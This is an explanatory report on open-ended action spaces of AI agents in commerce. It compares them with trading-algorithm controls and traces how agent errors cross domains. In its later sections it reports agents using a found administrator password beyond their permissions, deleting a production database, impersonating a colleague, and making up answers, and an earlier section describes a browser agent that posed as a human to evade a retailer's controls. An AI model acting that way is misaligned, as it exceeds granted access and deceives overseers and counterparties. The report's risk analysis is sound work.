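# Open-ended action spaces in agent commerce and failures that cross domains

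## What can a trading algorithm do, and what can a general AI agent do?

Agentic commerce is trade in which an AI agent acts for a person or business by finding products, negotiating terms and paying. An agent is a language model that repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the result. A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as a payment interface, a web browser or a program that runs code. Businesses also use agents to write software, answer customers and arrange meetings, and one agent can have the tools for several of these jobs at once.

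Trading algorithms are an older kind of software that commits its owner's money without a person making every decision, and they are a useful comparison because they can do so little. A system's action space is the set of actions it can take. A trading algorithm can only place, change and cancel orders. A general AI agent in a business may be able to sign contracts, send payments, buy goods, change code and email anyone. Its action space also includes whatever it can reach through code it writes or credentials it finds.

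These activities belong to different domains. A domain is an area of activity with its own systems, rules and people in charge. Accountants and a bank handle payments, lawyers handle contracts, and engineers handle software. A cross-domain failure begins with an error in one domain and does harm in another. Suppose a supplier charges 1,200 euros per unit, and an agent reads this as the price of a box of a hundred, or 12 euros per unit. Within purchasing, this leads to a muddled order. But the same agent may then list the product in the company's web shop at 15 euros and email a customer an offer of 500 units at that price. The mistake is now in the shop's software and in a possible contract, and the people in charge of those never saw the supplier's price list.

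### An order and its fields

An order is an instruction to buy or sell on a market. It has a few fields: the instrument (a particular share or bond, for example), the side (buy or sell), the price, the quantity and the timing. "Buy 500 shares of this company at no more than 20 euros, valid until the close" covers all five. An algorithm can place that order, change it (by cutting the quantity to 300, say) or cancel any part that has not yet been filled.

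European regulators define a trading algorithm by these fields. The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, defines an algorithm as any set of rules run by a computer that determines at least one "parameter" of an order without a person's decision. ESMA's examples of parameters are whether to initiate the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. Algorithmic trading is trading in financial instruments using such an algorithm.

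The definition of algorithmic trading excludes a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, as long as the execution is not algorithmic. It also excludes a simple router that only picks the trading venue. Some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they are sent, but ESMA still counts this as algorithmic trading because software determined what the orders contain.

The reasoning behind an order can be elaborate. ESMA mentions machine-learning strategies, programs that slice a large order into small ones, and programs that move an unfilled remainder from venue to venue by cancelling and replacing it. All of these still produce orders with the same few fields. ESMA also notes that an algorithm is specific to its context, perhaps to one asset class or venue, and that the rules require it to be testable and controllable. Firms must retest after a material change, and ESMA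 suggests they consider retesting when they deploy an algorithm in new instruments, venues or asset classes.

Pre-trade controls, the automatic checks on an order before it reaches the market, depend on this regularity. A program can compare a quantity with a limit regardless of why the algorithm chose that quantity. A bad order can still lose a lot of money or disturb a market, but it has a form that the firm knew beforehand.

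### The agent's loop, its tools and its tokens

An agent has no such standard output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a language model that produces the plan and the next step. The harness is software that turns the model's text into actions and turns the outcomes back into text for the model. It can also contain approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person agrees. The scaffold is further software that connects the model to particular tools and services. Reid and colleagues use "planning" to mean that the model's output looks like what a person would write when planning, and they make no claim about understanding or intent.

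Suppose an agent is told to buy twenty office chairs for under 4,000 euros by Monday. The model first outputs a search request, and the harness runs the search and returns a list of shops. The model picks one, the browser tool fills the basket, and the shop's page shows delivery on Wednesday. On the next turn of the loop, the agent may try another shop, split the order between two, or write to the supplier and ask for faster delivery. Nobody specified any of these steps. In *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Munday sees a mismatch between this behaviour and payment systems, which produce the same result whenever they receive the same input. An agent may phrase a request differently each time, take another path to its goal or retry a transaction in an unexpected way.

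These agents differ from other systems that run a loop in their general-purpose model and the range of tools around it. Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines and self-driving cars also run a loop, and a trading algorithm that reacts to the market does something similar.

Most tools work only if the service at the other end accepts the agent. For this the agent usually needs an access token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof that the holder may act. The scope of a token is the list of actions it permits. Hill, in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, describes how this works in Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe:

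1. The user grants the agent access to the wallet through OAuth, a standard way to let one program use an account at another service without handing over the password.
2. The agent creates a spend request, with some explanation of the purchase.
3. The user reviews the request and approves it.
4. Link returns a one-time card or a payment token, which can carry limits on amount, currency and merchant. The agent never receives the user's real card details.

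Credentials vary widely in scope. One may cover a single purchase at one shop, while a token for a company mailbox may let the holder send any text to any address. Some payment schemes add a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised an agent to buy or pay.

Typical business actions differ in the same way. Some consist of a few fields, much like an order, and others consist of free text.

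| Action | Tool | Domain | What the agent supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying supplies | Browser or shop interface | Purchasing | Product, quantity, address |
| Paying an invoice | Payment interface | Payments | Payee, amount, reference |
| Agreeing terms | Email or e-signature service | Contracts | Free text |
| Editing code | Code editor and code runner | Software | A program |
| Messaging a job applicant | Email or chat | Hiring | Free text |

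### What "open-ended" means

People call an agent's action space open-ended for several reasons, and it helps to keep them apart.

One reason is the number of tools. An agent that has 10 tools and makes 5 calls in a row, with repeats allowed, has 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences of tools, without counting the different contents each call could have. A trading algorithm with three actions has 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of the same length. Giving the agent an eleventh tool would raise its total to 161,051.

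Most of these sequences also cross domains. If the 10 tools are split evenly among five domains, only 5 × 2⁵ = 160 sequences stay inside one domain, and the other 99,840 touch at least two. A tester would have to run all 100,000 to try everything, so testing each tool separately covers very little. These figures don't measure how likely harm is, because agents do not pick tools at random and most of the sequences would be pointless.

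Free-form content can make even a single tool open-ended. An email tool counts as one tool in the sum above, yet an agent can use it to make an offer, accept one, end a contract, give away a trade secret or tell a colleague to pay an invoice. A thousand possible prices and a thousand possible quantities also make a million different orders, but the value of each order is its price times its quantity, so one limit on that value can separate the acceptable orders from the unacceptable ones. Emails can't be sorted by a similar calculation, because "We can supply 500 units at 15 euros" and "we could discuss 500 units at around 15 euros" are nearly the same text, but only the first looks like an offer that the customer could accept.

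Code execution goes further, because it lets an agent create actions that nobody listed. The agent can write a program that renames ten thousand files, queries a database or calls a payment service over the network. A developer may leave out the "delete record" tool to keep an agent from deleting customer records. But if the agent has a code runner and can read a file containing the database password, it can still delete the records with a few lines of code.

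That example shows the difference between granted and reachable actions. Granted actions are those the business meant to allow and wrote into the tool list and token scopes. Reachable actions, which make up the action space, are all those that the tools, tokens and network connections make possible, including ones nobody anticipated. The two sets are nearly the same for a trading algorithm with one connection to one exchange, but the reachable set can be much larger for an agent with a browser or a code runner.

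Parties other than the agent's owner can also grant or withhold permission. *Agentic Commerce* (Watson, Wiesbach and Sarracino, 2026), a report from an investment firm, describes Amazon's late 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. According to the report, a browser agent presented itself to Amazon as a person using Chrome and completed purchases in Amazon's checkout, bypassing the controls Amazon had built to detect automated behaviour. The browser let the agent make these purchases with the shopper's permission but without Amazon's.

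### How far agents buy on their own in late 2026

Munday describes four steps in which Visa, the card network, expects agents to take over payments. In the first, an agent recommends products. In the second, it makes payments that the user verifies. In the third, it pays by itself under rules set in advance, for instance by renewing a service when usage reaches a threshold. In the fourth, it handles a payment from start to finish and deals with other agents to do so.

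As late as June 2026, Watson and colleagues found that agents mainly recommended products and seldom bought them. OpenAI had opened a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and closed it within six months. In autumn 2026, companies launched new services in which agents can take a purchase as far as payment, which the user must verify each time. Stripe announced that Muse, Meta's personal agent, could check out at more than a million businesses through Link, and that users would be asked to approve the total of every purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published in November, describes a wallet that requires a security check for every purchase and is available first to Pro subscribers in the United States. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that users review the items, choose the card and approve with a face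 or fingerprint scan, and that some retailers ban agents from their sites.

ESMA's view of the trader who signs off orders seems to apply to these wallets too. The user approves a total, but software may have chosen the product and the shop. The companies also intend users to approve purchases less often. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, and Hill describes a similar plan for Link.

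The sums agents spend are still small. Stripe recorded 20 million dollars in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is roughly one two-thousandth of Stripe's total payments over the same days of 2025, which came to 40 billion dollars.

Agent commerce is growing fast, though. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, found that the number of agents using Link rose from about 70 in September to about 200 in mid-October, some of them built for work. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on the fraud-prevention company's network as in the previous peak season, though a multiple that large mostly reflects how few such orders there were in 2025.

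Shoppers remain wary of letting AI handle transactions, and they have some reason to be. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask.

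Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that customer-facing agents commonly have strict limits and narrow tasks, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. Agents that help staff, especially with code, commonly have more freedom, and firms rely on people or automatic tests to check their output. Most of these firms therefore do not yet use an agent that signs, pays, buys and programs for the business without supervision. However, the components of such an agent are already on sale, and a wallet's approval step covers only payments, not emails or file edits. Private users face even fewer restrictions, because they can run a broad agent such as OpenClaw, which pursues open-ended requests with a high degree of autonomy, without approval from a risk or compliance department.

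## How are the errors of trading algorithms contained?

Trading firms contain an algorithm's errors mainly with pre-trade controls. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6 (regulatory technical standard 6), sets the rules for these controls. The United Kingdom kept its own copy of the regulation after leaving the EU. Article 15 lists the controls, and a computer can run each one as a simple test.

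### The tests on an order

In the table below, p is an order's price and q is its quantity. The limits are invented and apply to an algorithm that mostly trades a share worth about 20 euros. Each bad order in the last column fails only the test in its row.

| Control | Test | Example limit | What the test blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | lowest price ≤ p ≤ highest price | 19 to 21 euros for this share | Buy 200 shares at 200 euros |
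| Maximum order value | p × q ≤ limit | 50,000 euros | Buy 5,000 shares at 20 euros |
| Maximum order volume | q ≤ limit | 10,000 shares | Buy 20,000 shares of another company at 1 euro |
| Message limit | messages sent in a period ≤ limit | 100 per second | The 101st message in a second |
| Execution throttle | runs of the strategy ≤ limit | 50 runs | The 51st run |
| Permission | instrument is on the trader's list | Listed shares only | Buy an oil contract |

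Under RTS 6, the firm sets the numerical limits. The price, value and volume tests are standard enough to have codes in a messaging format for electronic trading. The FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet* assigns them codes 1, 2 and 3 and links each to its paragraph of Article 15.

The value and volume tests use only the order being checked. The message limit and the throttle require a running count, and price collars must apply both to each order and over a period. When an algorithm reaches its throttle limit, the system shuts the strategy off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. Article 15 also requires limits on market and credit risk that reflect the firm's capital and, where appropriate, limits on the exposure of a single client, trader or desk, or of the whole firm.

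Algorithms often split a large order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders. A mistaken parent order for a million shares could pass the volume test in the table as 1,000 child orders of 1,000 shares. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply the limits to the parent and to each child, and to check the running total of the children against the parent. This last check is meant to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

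ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A trader cannot override a hard block, either by changing its settings or by slicing the order to get under the limit. A soft block is a warning that appears at a lower threshold, and the trader may dismiss it. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. If a firm wants to send an order that its controls have stopped, Article 15 allows this only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

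### The kill function and the American rule

Pre-trade controls can't recall an order that has already left the firm, so RTS 6 requires a kill function that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer to a question about the requirement, calls an effective kill function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, which lets it withdraw one algorithm's orders and leave the others in place.

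The United States has a similar regime for brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The rule ended what the industry called "naked" access, in which some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier with no filter.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) uses an example to explain why the checks must come before the trade. Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders per second, each for 300 shares at 20 dollars a share, and nobody notices for two minutes. By then it has sent 120,000 orders worth 6,000 dollars each, or 720 million dollars in total. RTS 6 requires firms' monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds of an event, but this algorithm could send 5,000 orders in that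 time.

The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), overlaps with Article 15 but is less specific about the tests. A broker must reject orders that exceed suitable price or size limits, orders in securities the customer may not trade, and orders that look like duplicates. It must also reject orders that would take the customer or the broker over a total credit or capital threshold. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

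### Why such simple tests work

Five properties make these tests workable: a closed list of actions, numeric fields, one gateway, a common unit and a cancel message.

Because the list of actions is closed, a firm can have a test for every action its algorithm can take. Article 15's message limit covers only submissions, changes and cancellations.

A computer can check a numeric field by comparing it with another number, without interpreting it. The instrument field holds a code, which the computer can look up in a list. These checks are also fast, which matters to firms that route orders in thousandths or millionths of a second.

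A gateway is a point that every order must pass on its way out of the firm. Firms and regulators had to make sure that every order passed through one, as the history of naked access shows. When a firm lends its market access to a client, RTS 6 now requires the client's orders to always pass through the firm's own controls, even if the client has controls too. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covered ten firms. At many of them, the checks ran on an internal server, and an order that failed a check could not leave the firm's gateway.

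A firm can set one limit for all its trading because orders for different assets can all be measured in money. For example, an order for 500 shares at 20 euros each and one for 100 bonds at 950 euros each have a combined value of 105,000 euros.

The firm can automate cancellations because the cancel message has a standard form and a known effect. The kill function sends that message for many orders at once.

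### Where the controls fall short

A cancel message has no effect on a filled order. The firm already owns the shares or owes them, and it can undo the trade only by trading in the opposite direction at whatever price the market offers. RTS 6 therefore limits the kill function to unexecuted orders.

Citigroup's London trading arm ran into this limit on 2 May 2022. A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth 58 million dollars but mistakenly created one worth 444 billion. According to the FCA, Citigroup's controls blocked 255 billion dollars and let 189 billion through to an algorithm designed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. By then the algorithm had sold shares worth 1.4 billion dollars, about 24 times the intended amount.

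*Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and large investment firms, explains how so much got through. The order set off 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks. The alerts appeared in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling through them. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York did. London did have a hard block on the value of each stock in the basket, but Citigroup had set the limit at $2 billion. It later cut the limit to $250 million.

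Monitoring failed as well. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and another team did not react to 284 alerts about orders each above 25 million dollars. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order's path from one system to the next and out to an exchange. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about 62 million pounds.

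Regulators disagree somewhat about how common such weaknesses are. ESMA coordinated a review of pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024, following a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. The review found that most firms had the controls but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust". In 2025 the FCA judged the controls adequate at all ten firms it reviewed, though in some cases it was unclear who was responsible for them. ESMA's finding is probably the better guide to the wider industry, because the FCA's sample was small and included only firms that specialise in trading.

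### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented failure of these controls happened at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes Knight's automated router, SMARS, which received parent orders from other parts of the firm's trading platform and sent child orders to the market. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but had left its code on the servers.

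Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter elsewhere in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new programme for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's developers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one, which left Power Peg on that server. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

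The programme started on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and no one acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received orders with the reused flag, started Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

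Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because those servers also held Power Peg and incoming orders now activated it there.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million executions, covering 154 stocks and over 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and owing shares worth about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Its trades also moved market prices. In 37 of the stocks, they made up more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by more than ten percent.

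Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### The controls that Knight lacked

Knight had checks on orders, but most of them came before the router. The customer interface, the order management system and the system for filling orders internally all had controls against erroneous orders. The 212 orders were valid when they passed these checks, and the error arose afterwards.

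Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving its router. The SEC's main example of a missing control is a comparison of those orders with the ones entering the router. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router if it behaved abnormally. One control capped an order's price at 9.5 percent beyond the best price on the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders.

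Even with working limits on the price and size of each order, most of the faulty orders would probably have passed. The executions averaged only about 100 shares each, and the only thing wrong with each was that the customer's order was already complete. A control could therefore detect the error only by adding orders up.

Knight did some of this adding up in its 33 Account, which collected executions that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a limit of 2 million dollars on its gross position, which counts shares owned and shares owed together, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop orders. The gross position reached about 6.65 billion dollars. If it grew at an even pace over the 45 minutes, it passed the limit within the first second. The choice of a gross limit also mattered, because the shares owned and owed largely cancelled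 out, and the difference between them was only about 350 million dollars.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed positions only after execution, raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also lagged when volumes were high. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

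An earlier accident could have exposed these gaps. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems.

### Was this a failure of trading?

Knight's loss happened because a technician failed to copy some code to a server, seven years after developers had broken a function without testing it. Neither mistake involved the three things a trading algorithm can do, and none of the tests in Article 15 applies to copying code. This was a cross-domain failure that began in software and caused harm in trading. It then caused legal trouble, because many of the unintended orders were short sales, which are sales of shares the seller does not own. US rules require sellers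 to mark such orders as short and arrange to borrow the shares, and Knight had done neither.

Trading was therefore never isolated from other domains, even though its algorithms have so few actions. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. RTS 6 requires checks of this kind. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new or substantially updated algorithm, and a designated person must review any material change to the live trading systems before it is made. The firm must record who made each change and who approved it.

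All the faulty orders left Knight through the same router. A control on the router's output could have counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped the router as soon as the count exceeded the number the customer wanted. ESMA's check on the running total of child orders now covers this case. A limit on the 33 Account, if connected to the system that sent orders, would have been less precise but would also have stopped the trading early, when the loss was a small fraction of what it became.

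Either control would have had to be placed after the faulty component, immediately before orders reached the market, which is where the SEC found Knight's controls inadequate. Both controls use only the orders and the resulting trades, so they would not have depended on anyone knowing about Power Peg or the eighth server. They would have worked the same way if the excess orders had come from a mistake in a trading strategy or a typing error.

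## How does one agent's error pass from one system to another?

Knight Capital's error could reach the market through only one router. An error by an agent that works in several systems has many more paths to spread, because the same model reads from one system and then acts in another.

### A map of the paths

A shop's agent might work with five systems: its own memory, purchasing, payments, contracts and the web shop's code. These can be drawn as a directed graph, in which each system is a point and an arrow, or edge, runs from A to B if the agent can use something it learns or holds in A, such as a price or a password, to act in B. To find every system that an error can reach, one follows the arrows from the system where it begins, then from each new system, until there are no more to add.

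If the agent can read and act in all five systems, the graph has 5 × 4 = 20 arrows. A sixth system would add ten, one to and one from each of the other five. A line of five programs, each passing data to the next, has only four arrows, and a sixth program would add one.

Removing just one of the 20 arrows doesn't protect any system. If the shop removes the arrow from purchasing to code, a purchasing error can still reach the code through memory, payments or contracts. To prevent this, the shop would have to remove all four arrows into the code by taking away the agent's ability to change it, though the agent could still read it. An agent that reads all five systems but acts only in purchasing has four arrows, all pointing into purchasing, so it can't carry a purchasing error to another system.

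Engineers often call the reachable part of such a graph the blast radius. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines it as whatever one mistake can reach before a new authorisation is required. By this definition, an approval step that stops the agent removes an arrow, but a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't, because the agent can still take the action. Some arrows don't appear in the agent's list of tools. In Jarmak's example, an agent that can't delete a backup directly may be able to take on an administrator's role, edit the access policy, or ask a less restricted service to delete it.

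The graph shows where an error could spread, but not how likely it is to spread there. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a similar graph for companies with several agents, whose permissions may look reasonable individually but give too much reach in combination. It treats a worrying connection as a reason to review the permissions, not as proof that anything has gone wrong. Judging how likely an error is to spread requires looking at how it crosses an arrow, which can happen in at least five ways.

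### A false belief kept in memory

Many agents save notes for later tasks. An error spreads when an agent saves a wrong fact, the harness puts that note into the model's input during another task, and the model plans as if the note were true. The new task may involve a different system from the one where the error began. The note may also have been correct when the agent saved it but have since become outdated.

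In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one error by giving a coding agent 150 tasks and changing only a single stored record. In one illustration, the record says that a protected branch of the code is unprotected, and the agent proposes to overwrite the branch against the project's rules. With the correct record, the agent completed 80.7% of the tasks correctly and safely and never took an unsafe action. With the wrong record, it completed 38.7% and took unsafe actions in 42.7%. Deleting the record cut unsafe actions to 9.3%, but the agent still completed only 45.3% of the tasks because it lacked information it needed.

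The damage also carried over to later tasks. Peng and colleagues ran sequences of four tasks and cleared everything except the agent's memory after each one. With a wrong record in memory, the agent got 1.0% of the later tasks right, compared with 91.7% when the record was correct. Asking for approval before each action prevented unsafe actions but didn't correct the record, so the agent would propose the same mistake again. The researchers chose records that mattered to each task, so these figures don't show how often memory goes wrong in practice. In 100 real coding sessions, they found 40 possible cases of an agent relying on old information despite evidence against it, though a model did the initial labelling.

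A false belief can also produce more false beliefs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule in an agent's memory may shape its later work, which the agent then uses to write new notes. Deleting the original rule would leave those notes in place. Removing a false belief can still help. In a building game described in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent's memory contained the false belief that it should throw blocks to build towers because placing them was unreliable. After the researchers erased that belief, the agent built taller towers.

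### An access token that works in several systems

A service that receives an access token checks whether the token is valid and covers the requested action. It usually can't detect that the token was meant for another job. If one token works in both purchasing and the code repository, a mistaken plan in purchasing can lead to a change in the code. An agent may also find a more powerful token while it works, as happened at PocketOS, where an agent deleted the company's production database in April 2026.

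Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested this by placing an administrator's password in a database table. They gave the agents restricted permissions and ordinary tasks, such as tidying up old data. The agents used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but they rarely came across it. Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20, while Gemma-4-12B saw it in 34 and used it in 4. Most uses came after the database had refused a request. In the one task designed to tempt them, the agents never found the password, but in 127 of 288 trials they guessed at administrator accounts, and the database refused every guess. The study tested only small models that run on local hardware, so the rates may be quite different for the models that businesses usually buy.

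Companies often give agents broad access from the start through permission inheritance, in which an agent runs with all the access of the person who created it. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about the risks of agents. One, who works in healthcare, described an employee who is allowed to see patients' health records. If that employee creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't allowed to see the records, the colleague can get them by asking the agent.

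Other practitioners worried about chains of agents, where a company's agent deals with an outside agent that has access to yet another company's systems. They wanted maps, much like the graph above, that show what an agent can do directly and through its second- and third-degree connections. In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic blocks on policy violations as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and their interviews record practitioners' fears without measuring how often such failures happen.

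Software practitioners have similar complaints. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that agents must rely on the permission systems of ordinary operating systems, which were not designed for such fine distinctions. In its survey, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer-grained controls. One interviewee said that an agent with full permission sometimes did more than asked, such as creating extra files.

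### An output that the next system accepts as valid input

Most software checks the form of its input. A quantity field may require a whole number between 1 and 1,000, and 480 passes whether the sender meant bottles or cases. The receiving system then acts on the number and returns a normal confirmation, so the agent sees no sign of trouble.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one value in an agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. The tool then returned a correct result for the wrong input. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, one with the change and one without, the share of wrong final results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where the altered call ran without an error message, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. The models were old and often failed even without interference, so the increase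 matters more than the totals.

Agents also often miss wrong values that tools return. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced faults into tools used by six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so some apparent detections were probably false alarms. Telling the agents to check every result made no measurable difference.

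*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) calls this pattern silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data as soon as it arrives and builds on it. In 554 of 609 runs with a fault, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a made-up answer. A tool that crashes may therefore be safer than one that returns a believable mistake, because the crash gives the agent a message to react to.

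### A commitment that creates further duties

When an agent places an order or signs a contract, the other party will usually rely on it. If the agreement is binding, the business must then do certain things on set dates, such as paying a deposit, taking delivery and paying the balance. Each of these later comes up as an ordinary task. For example, an invoice comes in, it matches a real order, and the agent pays it.

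The error can pass from purchasing to payments without a further mistake, because paying a valid invoice is correct. Switching the agent off doesn't stop the error, because the supplier will still deliver the goods and ask for payment. The link between purchasing and payments now runs through another company, so the owner can't remove it by withdrawing the agent's tokens.

These duties also give people a chance to notice the error. A bookkeeper who expects an invoice for 600 dollars will probably question one for 14,400. But if the same agent orders the goods and pays the invoices, that comparison may never happen. Experiments provide little evidence about this route, because many use simulated tools. The services in Gurram's and Kraishan's tests, for example, had no supplier behind them to send a bill the following month.

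### A repair attempted with another kind of action

An agent may notice the effect of an error without finding its cause. It then looks for an action that will remove the effect, and its tools may let it take one in a different domain. If it does, the original error remains and the agent has also made a change in another system.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory for Alex. It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied and the account still under the wrong name. A messaging problem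 had led the agent to change the company's user accounts, which had nothing to do with the task.

The agents in Kaya and colleagues' experiment did something similar when they used the administrator's password, mostly to try to change a database's structure, which their own permissions didn't allow. Even returning an agent to an earlier saved state can go wrong, for instance by causing it to repeat a payment.

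### An invented example: 480 bottles

A shop needs 480 bottles. Its supplier sells them in cases of 24 at $120 a case, so the shop should order 20 cases for $2,400. The owner created the shop's agent under her own account, so it has all her access. Some months ago, the agent saved a note that the quantity field on the supplier's form counts bottles, but the supplier has since changed the field to count cases.

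The agent enters 480. The supplier's system accepts this as a valid quantity, and the shop has now ordered 11,520 bottles.

| What the agent does | Domain | Route | Amount or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 480 cases instead of 20 | Purchasing | A false belief kept in memory, then an output accepted as valid input | $57,600 instead of $2,400 |
| Pays a 25% deposit | Payments | A commitment that creates further duties | $14,400 instead of $600 |
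| Signs a three-month storage contract at $1,000 a month | Contracts | A commitment that creates further duties, since the shop must take delivery and has no room | $3,000 |
| Edits the pricing code to clear the glut | Software | A repair attempted with another kind of action, using an access token that works in several systems | 20% off every price |

The order is the only step based on a mistake about the form. The deposit is correct for an order of that size, and the shop does need somewhere to store 480 cases. The agent has committed the shop to spending $60,600, although a cap on payments would apply only to the deposit and the rent as they fall due. If 480 bottles normally last a month, the order will last two years, and three months of storage won't be nearly enough.

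The price cut spreads the error to products unrelated to bottles. An item that costs the shop $70 and normally sells for $100 earns a gross profit of $30. At $80, it earns only $10, so the shop would have to sell three times as many to earn the same amount. Cancelling the bottle order would not restore the prices, because the pricing code has no link to the order.

### Where errors enter, and which controls reach them

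The supplier's confirmation would probably have mentioned 480 cases or 11,520 bottles, so the agent would have had evidence of its mistake before it paid. Wang and colleagues found in November 2026 that agents often have such evidence and fail to use it. They examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, drawn from two public collections. For each run, the AI model Claude read the whole log and identified the earliest error that led to the failure. It also recorded how the error spread, whether anything in the log contradicted it, and which controls could have caught it.

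In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median error appeared 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 71 of the 95 runs, the error first affected the agents' plans or what they took to be true. The most common cause was a wrong decision made with adequate information (40 runs), followed by made-up facts or results (25 runs).

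In 85 runs, the error moved between at least two parts of the system. A typical error started in one agent's plan, went into a message to another agent and ended in an action. Wang and colleagues call these parts, which include plans, messages and files, domains. Their count therefore doesn't measure how often errors pass between areas such as payments and contracts.

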